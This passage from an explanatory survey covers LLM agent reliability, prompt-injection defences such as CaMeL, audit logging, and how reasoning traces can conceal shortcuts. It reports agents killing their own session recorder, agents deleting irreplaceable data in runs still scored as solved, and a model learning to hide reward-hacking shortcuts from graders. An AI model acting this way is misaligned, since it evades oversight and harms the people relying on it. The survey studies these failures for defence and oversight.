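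The number of tokens PoS uses is a more serious objection. On RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, it used 1.8 million tokens per case, five times as many as the plain transcript, and 84% of them went into maintaining and checking the belief. Luo and colleagues did not report how well the plain agent would do with the same number of tokens. It might, for example, attempt each case five times and give the most common diagnosis. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the belief and how much from the extra computation. The evidence for StateAct is better on this point. A full ALFWorld run with GPT-3.5 cost about $8 with either StateAct or ReAct, because StateAct's prompts were longer but it finished in 19 steps on average instead of 31.

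RCA-100 and ClinDiag show that the gains extend beyond household games, but none of the tests of explicit records had a coding agent work on a real project for days. Such an agent can learn much about the current state by opening files and running tests, so writing down detailed beliefs about the code may add too little to justify the effort. It has more to gain from a short record of what it can't look up, such as its promises and the reasons for its earlier choices.

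## Why the behaviour of observing agents is hard to predict

A record of promises and reasons may keep an agent on task, but the user can't use it to predict what the agent will do next. Someone who lets an agent handle a shop's refunds may want to know whether it will reach the goal, what route it will take, and what it will do in a situation nobody has tested. Answering one of these questions often doesn't help answer the others. An agent might fix a bug in every run but edit different files each time. A fixed script takes the same steps every time, but it fails once someone renames a column it uses.

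### How two runs come apart

An agent chooses its actions partly at random, so two runs of the same task can differ from the start. Suppose it has to fix the failing discount test. In one run, it searches for "discount" and opens invoice.py, where the fault is. In another, it searches for "price" and opens catalogue.py, which contains an older price calculation. The transcripts now differ, so the model would probably choose different actions in each run even without further randomness. In the second run, it may spend ten steps on the old calculation.

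If two runs with identical transcripts choose the same next action with probability q, they match for n steps with probability qⁿ. When q is 0.95, the probability of matching is 36% for 20 steps and 0.6% for 100.

Two runs that have diverged can converge again if both agents find the same fault, but the transcript makes this less likely. Herbert, the can-collecting robot, headed home whenever it was holding a can, regardless of how it had got the can. Two language-model agents, by contrast, can arrive at identical files and still act differently, because each also reads the transcript of its own run.

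Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 bug reports. Runs on the same bug often split within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small differences grew into different strategies. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, the model should in theory always choose the most likely one, but runs still split because rounding errors vary with the hardware and with how the provider groups requests, and a tiny error can change which token is most likely. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, a temperature of zero also cut the share of bugs solved from 31.4% to 20.4%.

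Differences can also start in the environment. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) made cosmetic changes to the screen that had no bearing on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 61.2% of tasks in all three runs when the screen was unchanged, but only 55.7% when two of the three runs had an altered screen. GPT-5 had a smaller drop that could be due to chance, and Kimi 2.5's results hardly changed.

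In short tasks, agents vary details such as search terms and dates more than the order in which they use tools. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six older models ten times each on 19 office tasks, using simulated tools that always gave the same reply to the same request. On a scale where 1 means identical, tool order scored 0.87 and the details scored 0.69. Varying the details had no measurable effect on success, but agents were right 90.2% of the time when tool order was more stable and 61.2% when it was less stable.

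Yagubyan also found that 60% of differences first appeared in the first two calls, and proposed that a monitor need only check those two calls. But even the hard tasks averaged three calls, so there were few later calls in which differences could first appear. On longer tasks, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that agents used similar types of action from run to run but in a less consistent order.

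### How often an agent succeeds every time

A varying route matters less if the agent always reaches the goal. To measure this, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had agents serve simulated airline and retail customers and introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. If an agent succeeds in c of n recorded runs, the estimate for that task is

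C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With nine successes in ten runs, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 80%. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

If an agent has a 90% chance of solving a task and the runs are independent, it will solve the task eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. This calculation does not apply to an average success rate over many tasks. An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the other has an average of 90%, and its pass^8, the average chance of solving a task in all eight runs, is also 90%. In general, if p is the chance of solving a given task, the average of pᵏ over tasks is at least as large as (the average of p)ᵏ, and the gap grows as tasks differ more in difficulty.

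Two 2026 benchmarks show a large gap of this kind. In *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), agents complete auditors' spreadsheets for invented companies. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, 20 times each. The last column below shows what the result would be if every task had the average chance of success.

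| Test | Model | Success in one run | Number of runs | Success in all runs | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61% | 8 | about 25% | 2% |
| FinancialAuditBench | Best of 11 models | 69.2% | 8 | 44.4% | 5% |
| Li, Ko and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 20 | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Li, Ko and colleagues | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 20 | 17.6% | under 0.01% |
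| Li, Ko and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 20 | 10.9% | under 0.01% |

Claude Opus 5 solved 241 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs and averaged about 36% on the rest. A user can't tell from its overall average of 66.5% which group a new task belongs to. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once, but few of them dependably.

An average score can also hide variation, because good luck on one task offsets bad luck on another. If an agent had a 50% chance of passing each of 500 tasks, its total score would typically move by only about 2 percentage points between runs, though nobody could predict the result of any single task. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test on unfamiliar codebases, Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score from run to run but the least consistent results across repeated attempts at the same task.

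An agent can be more consistent than another and still solve fewer tasks. In the same test, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. Someone who can check several attempts and keep the best might therefore prefer Opus, while someone who has to rely on one might prefer Astra.

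Strong models can be very consistent on some kinds of work. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long chains of requests to online services, the leading models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 points lower when they had to succeed in all five runs than they did on average. The small model GPT-5.4-mini scored 26.3 points lower. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), where agents program inside a game engine, the success rate was about 31 points lower when agents had to solve a task in all five runs than when one success in five was enough. This comparison tends to give a larger gap because it starts from the best run instead of the average.

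Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found only small gains in overall reliability, with moderate progress on customer service and almost none on GAIA's research questions. Their measure of consistent outcomes may be part of the explanation. It averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task, so an agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If an older model never solves a task and a newer one solves it half the time, the score for that task drops from 1 to 0, although most users would prefer the newer model.

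GPT-4o also reworded each request in five ways without changing its meaning. For example, a request to cancel a subscription might become a request to end a plan. Many models did noticeably worse on the reworded requests, and the latest models were only modestly better. Most models handled tool faults better than rewording.

Clearer requests help agents succeed more consistently. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share that GPT-5 completed in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. However, they took the missing details from the programs that scored the tasks, and an ordinary user may not know in advance which details matter.

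Running an agent several times can expose some of its mistakes. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), four models answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times each, averaging between 2.3 and 4.2 different routes per question. Models were right 82–87% of the time on questions where they took at most two routes, but only 41–65% of the time where they took four or more, partly because those questions were harder. However, on 5.5–10% of questions, the agent kept to one or two routes and its usual answer was wrong. An early wrong action often committed the agent to a bad path, so taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. Repeating a run is also unsafe if each attempt sends an email or moves money.

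### Situations nobody tested

Repeated test runs can miss failures even on known tasks, and they provide limited evidence about unfamiliar ones. An agent that fails 3% of the time would pass 100 independent runs in a row about 5% of the time. And 100 successes on ordinary refunds may provide no evidence of how the agent would handle a customer who wants a refund for an order the shop has already lost. The models in Hui and colleagues' tests, for example, ranked differently once the environment could change.

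It would help if agents could predict their own failures. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after a task. In recent models, average confidence is closer to the success rate than in earlier ones. But to decide which answers to check, a user needs confidence to be higher on successes than on failures. On GAIA, recent models have not clearly improved at this, and some of the newest do worse than earlier ones.

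### Whoever writes the text can steer the agent

An agent's observations include web pages, emails and reviews written by strangers. If observations steer its actions, whoever writes the observed text can steer the agent. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because the harness puts the user's instructions and the observations into the same transcript, and a model can mistake one for the other. An average success rate is a poor guide to this risk because attackers deliberately choose text to steer the agent.

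An agent can't ignore every instruction it reads, because some are part of the task. For example, a checkout page may include an instruction for the customer to log in first.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend restricting the agent so that, once it has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences. Their six designs differ in how much an observation can influence, as three of them illustrate:

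- An action selector turns a request into one of a few ready-made actions and never reads the results. A shop's agent might only be able to send a link to the customer's last order or open the password page.
- In map-reduce, separate copies of the model each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as whether it is an invoice. A misleading file can get itself counted as an invoice but cannot affect how the agent treats the other files.
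- A plan-then-execute agent settles its list of actions first. If a user wants today's schedule sent to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and email the contents to the boss's address. Text in the calendar can change what the email says but cannot add a step or change the recipient.

The third design can also save tokens, but here its purpose is to keep untrusted text away from the choice of actions. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the idea further by replacing the list with a program. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how it works:

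1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores each result as a variable whose contents the planning model never reads.
3. If the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools.
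4. The interpreter labels every value to track where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against a set of rules. One rule might forbid emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

Untrusted text can therefore influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new one. It may still change the data that the program's actions use, and the labels and rules in the last step guard against this. The guarantee applies to a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it can fail when several agents work together, because one agent's untrusted data may reach another as an instruction. They restored it by sending instructions and data between agents separately.

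### What the protection costs

CaMeL was the most effective defence overall in *AutoDojo* (2026), but it also reduced task completion more than any other defence with four of the five models tested. The reduction is greatest when the agent has to find out what to do along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) consists of 60 shopping, software and household tasks that all require the agent to change its plan and follow helpful instructions it finds as it works. The table gives results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with runs without attacks in the middle columns.

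| Defence | How it restricts the agent | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o | Attacks that succeeded, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No restriction | 53.3% | 51.7% | 37.8% | 20.6% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 1.7% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the task | 6.7% | 25.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
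| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 36.7% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the program at the start | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completes none of the tasks in this test, which makes it easy to protect, so its perfect security means little. But the test consists entirely of tasks that CaMeL's design rules out. AgentDojo, the older benchmark on which CaMeL did well, has the opposite bias, since only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. How much a user would lose by using CaMeL depends on their own mix of tasks, which neither benchmark measures.

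Other defences have the same difficulty. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 34 of 41 published defences cannot handle tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow instructions from another source, such as a configuration file.

A planner can recover some of this flexibility by writing more branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that click through ordinary programs. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used. The paper reports that this design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. On the first attempt, the protected agent completed 31 of 109 tasks, or 28%. That rate somewhat overstates the loss,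 because the 109 appear to be the tasks that the unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved in its own run, and it would probably not solve all of them again.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from their version of CaMeL tended to shrink as the planning model became more capable, and was modest for the strongest models. Another approach leaves the loop as it is and trains the model to resist instructions in the text it reads. In *SecPO* (2026), a model trained this way completed 43 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks, the same number as without the training. In one of them, it looked up the rating of a pair of shoes, found it was too low, and bought a better-rated pair within the budget. Such training makes attacks less likely to succeed but, unlike CaMeL, gives no guarantee.

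### A known route or a known limit

A fixed plan makes an agent's steps predictable, so a person can inspect them beforehand, but it does not make the outcome predictable. For example, if a shop changes its refund form overnight, the agent will carry out exactly the steps the user approved and the customer will get no refund.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested whether reusing a plan makes success more repeatable. They set the temperature to zero for three small models, then also gave each model the same broad plan in every run. The table gives the share of tasks completed in all three runs.

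| Model | Ordinary runs | Temperature zero | Temperature zero and a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Adding the plan helped one model, made little difference to another and made the third perform worse. These plans only guided the models, which still chose each click after looking at the screen, so the result may not apply to a program that an interpreter enforces.

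Someone who mainly wants to prevent serious harm may not need to predict which steps the agent will take. If the refund agent can pay out no more than $500 a day, it cannot lose more than that in refunds, whatever it reads and whatever order it works in. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete its records. Ordinary software can enforce both limits while leaving the agent free to observe and change course. The agent can still make bad choices within these limits, such as refunding the wrong customers.

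Narrower limits give more protection but bring back the problem of planning ahead. Li, Wen and colleagues found that Tool Filter blocked tools that looked unnecessary at the start but became essential later. Progent could revise its permissions, but with many tools available, its mistakes built up until it had blocked almost everything useful. In *ActGuard* (2026), the agent instead predicts only which tools it might need at the next step, and a checker compares its next action with that prediction. An unexpected tool is suspicious but not automatically forbidden, since the latest observation may have given the agent a good reason to use it.

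The harness could also ask a person to approve each sensitive action, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe ones. A daily spending limit doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention, and the shop can base it on how much it can afford to lose, without guessing which tools the agent will need.

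## What the logs of an observe-act loop reveal and conceal

A daily spending limit caps how much money a refund agent can lose, but if the agent pays the wrong customer, someone still has to work out what happened. Suppose a shop's agent refunded $180 on 3 March for a parcel the customer had received, and the manager investigates in May. The manager needs to find out what the agent did, what it had seen, why it acted and whether it would do the same again.

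The payment record shows that the agent issued the refund, but the order page may no longer show what the agent saw. The page lists the parcel as delivered in May and may have listed it as lost on 3 March. If it did, the refund was a sensible decision based on bad data, and the shop should fix its link to the courier. If the page already listed the parcel as delivered, the shop should fix the agent instead.

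### Why the loop is easy to record

According to Brooks, one characteristic of his kind of robot is that an observer sometimes cannot point to one event or place in the system as the cause of an action. The robot Herbert started moving its arm when its wheels stopped, so it would presumably also have done so if the wheels had jammed. Its behaviours sent each other no messages, so there were none to record. An investigator would have had to log every sensor and motor, then work out how they had affected one another through the room.

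A language-model agent's tool calls and their results all pass through the harness, which can save them with a few lines of code. *TRAIL* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in agents' logs, uses a format based on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what happens inside ordinary software. A company can therefore keep its agents' steps alongside the logs of its website and databases.

The manager can trace the refund to the model call that produced it because the agent has the central control that Brooks wanted to avoid. But the difficulty he described moves inside that call, where the cause lies somewhere in a computation that involves billions of numbers and that the harness does not record.

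With the payment tool switched off, the manager can rerun a saved call 20 times, giving the same model the same text, and count how often it outputs a refund request. If it does so 14 times, the best estimate is 70%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. This tests only one decision. Repeating the whole run is harder, because runs diverge and the shop's records have changed since March. Both tests need the exact version of the model, which its provider may have withdrawn by May.

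### What goes missing

If the harness saved only the address of the order page, the manager will see the page as it is in May. A fingerprint would show that the page has changed but not what it used to contain. The log should therefore include a copy of the page, or a pointer to a stored version that nobody can overwrite. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* describes agents that visit useful pages and confidently give well-formed answers based on stale evidence. Scoring the final answer does not reveal this problem, but a reviewer could use dated copies to check how old the evidence was.

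Saving everything takes less space than you might expect from the token counts. Each call mostly resends text from earlier ones, so a log can store each piece of text once and list which pieces went into each call. Privacy is a harder problem because the saved pages contain customers' names and addresses, which the shop has to protect and eventually delete.

Compaction can mislead even someone with a log of every step. Suppose the agent read at step 6 that the customer had already received a replacement, but a summary written at step 10 left this out. The model no longer had that fact when it approved the refund, but the manager finds it at step 6 and concludes that the agent ignored it. To prevent this mistake, the log has to show the text the model received at each call, including any summaries.

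Actions can also have effects that never reach the harness. A script may print "done" whether it changed one file or fifty. Finding out requires comparing the files before and after, or checking the records of the service that made the change. An agent can also stop the recording. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent killed the process that was recording its session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved. The recorder should run where the agent has no permission to interfere with it.

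The agent's beliefs are the hardest thing to recover from a log. An ordinary transcript contains many statements about the world, some of them outdated, and nothing marks which ones the agent was relying on. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long data-analysis sessions. Errors specific to long sessions ranged from 52% of failures for GPT-5.4 to 69% for Kimi-K2.6. Many of these errors involved choosing, updating or restoring the wrong state of the analysis, and fewer involved failing to recall earlier information. For example, an agent might keep using a filtered table after the user asked for the full one. Both tables would be in the log, and a reader might struggle to tell which one the agent had in mind.

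An entry for the refund could close most of these gaps:

| Field | Sample entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Run 4417, step 14, 3 March, 14:05:10 | Puts the action in order |
| Versions | Exact model, temperature, harness and tools | Allows a replay |
| Text the model received | Instructions, summary of steps 1–9, steps 10–13 in full | Shows what survived compaction |
| Evidence | Order 8812, read at 14:05:02, status "lost", copy saved | Preserves what the agent saw |
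| Stated belief | Parcel lost (step 13); no earlier refund (step 12) | Can be compared with the evidence |
| Stated reason | Shop policy allows refunds for lost parcels | Gives a motive to test |
| Action | Refund $180 to the original card | Shows what the agent requested |
| Permission | Allowed; $240 of the $500 daily limit already used | Shows which rule applied |
| Reply | "Accepted", payment 5521 | Shows what the service reported |
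| Confirmed effects | Payment ledger shows one refund; customer received one email | Catches duplicates and side effects |
| Fingerprint | Computed from this entry and the previous fingerprint | Exposes later changes |

The last field uses a standard technique. If eᵢ is the current entry and H is the function that computes a fingerprint, then

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the shop should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a separate system.

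A full entry for every step would be excessive. The shop could save all observations but record statements of belief and confirmed effects only for actions that change something, which are a small minority of steps.

### Finding the mistake

Even with a complete log of a 200-step run, someone still has to find where the run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software bugs, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. To count as a mistake, a step had to commit the agent to something, be wrong on the evidence available at that moment, and lead away from any route to a solution. Reviewers can judge the second condition only if the log records what the agent had seen.

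The annotators found a first mistake in 1,122 runs, and in 69.5% of those the agent never solved the task. Agents that noticed the mistake usually did so because the environment had returned an error message. Noticing made almost no difference to recovery. About three-quarters of the bug-fixing agents recovered either way, compared with under a fifth of the terminal agents. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two groups to feedback, since a failing test catches errors that the agent has overlooked. The terminal tasks may also have been harder.

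After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in bug fixing and 5.3% in terminal work. After a wrong step, it was wrong 40.4% and 58.1% of the time. Part of this difference must come from hard tasks producing more errors of every kind, so it overstates how much one mistake causes the next. At these rates, a streak of wrong steps would last about two steps on average. Agents then went back to steps that were reasonable in themselves but built on a faulty result. This helps explain why about 84% of failed runs in these two areas ended on a step that looked correct, and why an auditor who reads only the end of the log will usually find nothing wrong.

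In about 43% of failed runs, the annotators found no single decisive mistake, and there may be no one point where these runs went wrong.

Two language models sorted 6,967 mistakes from the bug-fixing and terminal runs into types. Two of the types concern observation directly:

- "Unchecked state" means that the agent assumed something about its environment without looking. It belongs to a family of tool and environment mistakes that made up 6.9% of the total.
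- "Hallucinated state" means that the agent believed a result the observation did not support. It belongs to a family of perception mistakes that made up 1.5%.

So together they account for at most 8.4% of mistakes. This probably understates the harm from not looking, because a broader type, assuming something untrue about the code or environment, falls under reasoning, which made up 10.8%. Tool and environment mistakes were also more likely to be new errors instead of consequences of earlier ones (75%, compared with 35% of faulty actions). The sorting was rough, with the two models reaching a kappa of 0.66 on families but only 0.30 on individual types. Neither model used the type for missing a change in the environment, perhaps because little in these benchmarks changes unless the agent changes it.

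Some runs did damage even though the benchmark scored them as solved. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The log of such a run contains an ordinary delete command and no error. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, and a search for suspicious text patterns would have missed 77% of them.

People cannot read every log this closely, so Rahman and colleagues tested whether language models could do it. The table covers 600 bug-fixing runs, 306 of which failed.

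| Model | Found the exact first mistake | Within three steps of it | Failed runs it flagged | Flagged runs that had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 70.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 82.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 31.7% | 66.0% |

Flagging every run would have been right 51% of the time, so the last column is less impressive than it looks. Getting within three steps is more useful, because a person can then read seven steps instead of the whole log. Stronger models released since then may do better.

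Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model, Scout, on 1,904 labelled runs, and it located first mistakes better than the large models. They also used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench, the attempts Scout chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so that gain amounts to seven or eight of them. The gains were smaller on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench (2.4 percentage points) and the biology benchmark BixBench (3.1 points).

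These gains support the paper's title less than they seem to. Scout chose the attempt it rated most likely to be correct, which didn't require finding the mistakes in the others, and nobody used its findings to repair a run. The method also needs several complete attempts, which is fine in a sandbox but not for an agent that pays refunds. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a similar model could interrupt an agent at its first mistake, but they didn't test this.

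### Written reasons as evidence of motive

The agent's stated reason may not explain the refund, as a finding in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), suggests. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task, such as writing code that just returns the answer a test expects.

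During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

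Anyone counting the words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half. If the 26% increase roughly reflects the change in the total number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts about quadrupled and mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth.

Reasoning that doesn't mention a shortcut is still some evidence that there wasn't one. Suppose an agent takes shortcuts on 10% of tasks and never mentions one it did not take. If the reasoning for a task mentions no shortcut, the chance that the agent took one anyway is

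(0.1 × 0.112) / (0.1 × 0.112 + 0.9) ≈ 1.2%

at the rate from the start of training, and about 3.9% at the rate from the end. The evidence has become about three times weaker, and nothing in the log would tell the auditor so. Only the developer knows whether training put pressure on the model's reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write there.

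One small run can't show how often deployed agents conceal their motives. Models also differ in how well they can control their reasoning, and developers have not always known how well. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any current model, but nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist.

Replaying the call is a better way to test why the agent acted. If the agent wrote that it issued a refund because the parcel was lost, the manager can change only that word to "delivered" in the saved text and run the call another 20 times. If the model still outputs a refund request about as often, the parcel's status probably had little effect on the decision.

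### Keeping control outside the model

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a general account of why these agents are so easy to log and restrict. It divides an agent into a learned core, which produces text, and an engineered runtime, roughly the harness, which turns the text into actions. The title alludes to Descartes's separation of mind and body, but the argument is only about software design. Permissions, stopping rules, retry rules and the format of the agent's memory are all in the runtime, and the model receives information about them only if the runtime puts it in the transcript. The refund agent's $500 limit, for example, is in the runtime, so the shop can read it, change it and record every payment it blocks without retraining the model.

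One drawback is that the model and the harness can exchange information only through text, whereas a brain's systems for prediction, memory and movement exchange signals continuously. If a model is unsure whether a parcel is lost, the harness can act on that doubt only if the model expresses it in a form the harness can process, and the designers have to foresee that it will matter. Changing the format of a prompt or a tool description can also change behaviour considerably, so a log should record the harness's version as well as the model's. For the same reason, a poor harness can make a model look less capable than it is, and a small fix can later bring a large, unexpected jump in what the agent can do.

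The paper compares three places to put control:

| Design | Where control sits | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded service | With people and institutions | Gives advice and checks work without acting by itself | People may trust it too much or be persuaded by it |
| Cartesian agent | Shared between model and runtime | Gains abilities quickly through tools and is easy to log | Bottleneck, sensitivity to the runtime, and errors that build up |
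| Integrated agent | Mostly inside the learned system | Copes better where feedback is plentiful | Harder to restrict or audit |

This argument is conceptual and includes no measurement of how much ability an agent loses to the bottleneck. The loss is probably small for refunds, because a decision depends on a few facts and can wait several seconds. It would be much larger for a robot adjusting its grip, and the robot harness Thea already leaves continuous movement to lower-level controllers. An integrated agent would also bring back the problem Brooks described. If a network learned its own memory and stopping rules, an auditor would have no separate place to read them.

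### The EU's logging duty

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This category covers many systems used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, so an agent that fixes bugs or handles ordinary refunds would usually fall outside it. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but they don't generally have to include everything the system observed. The Act specifies what logs must contain only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those logs must include the time of each use and the input that led to a match.

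An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it. If neither does, a company whose hiring agent rejected someone in January could have deleted the log by August.
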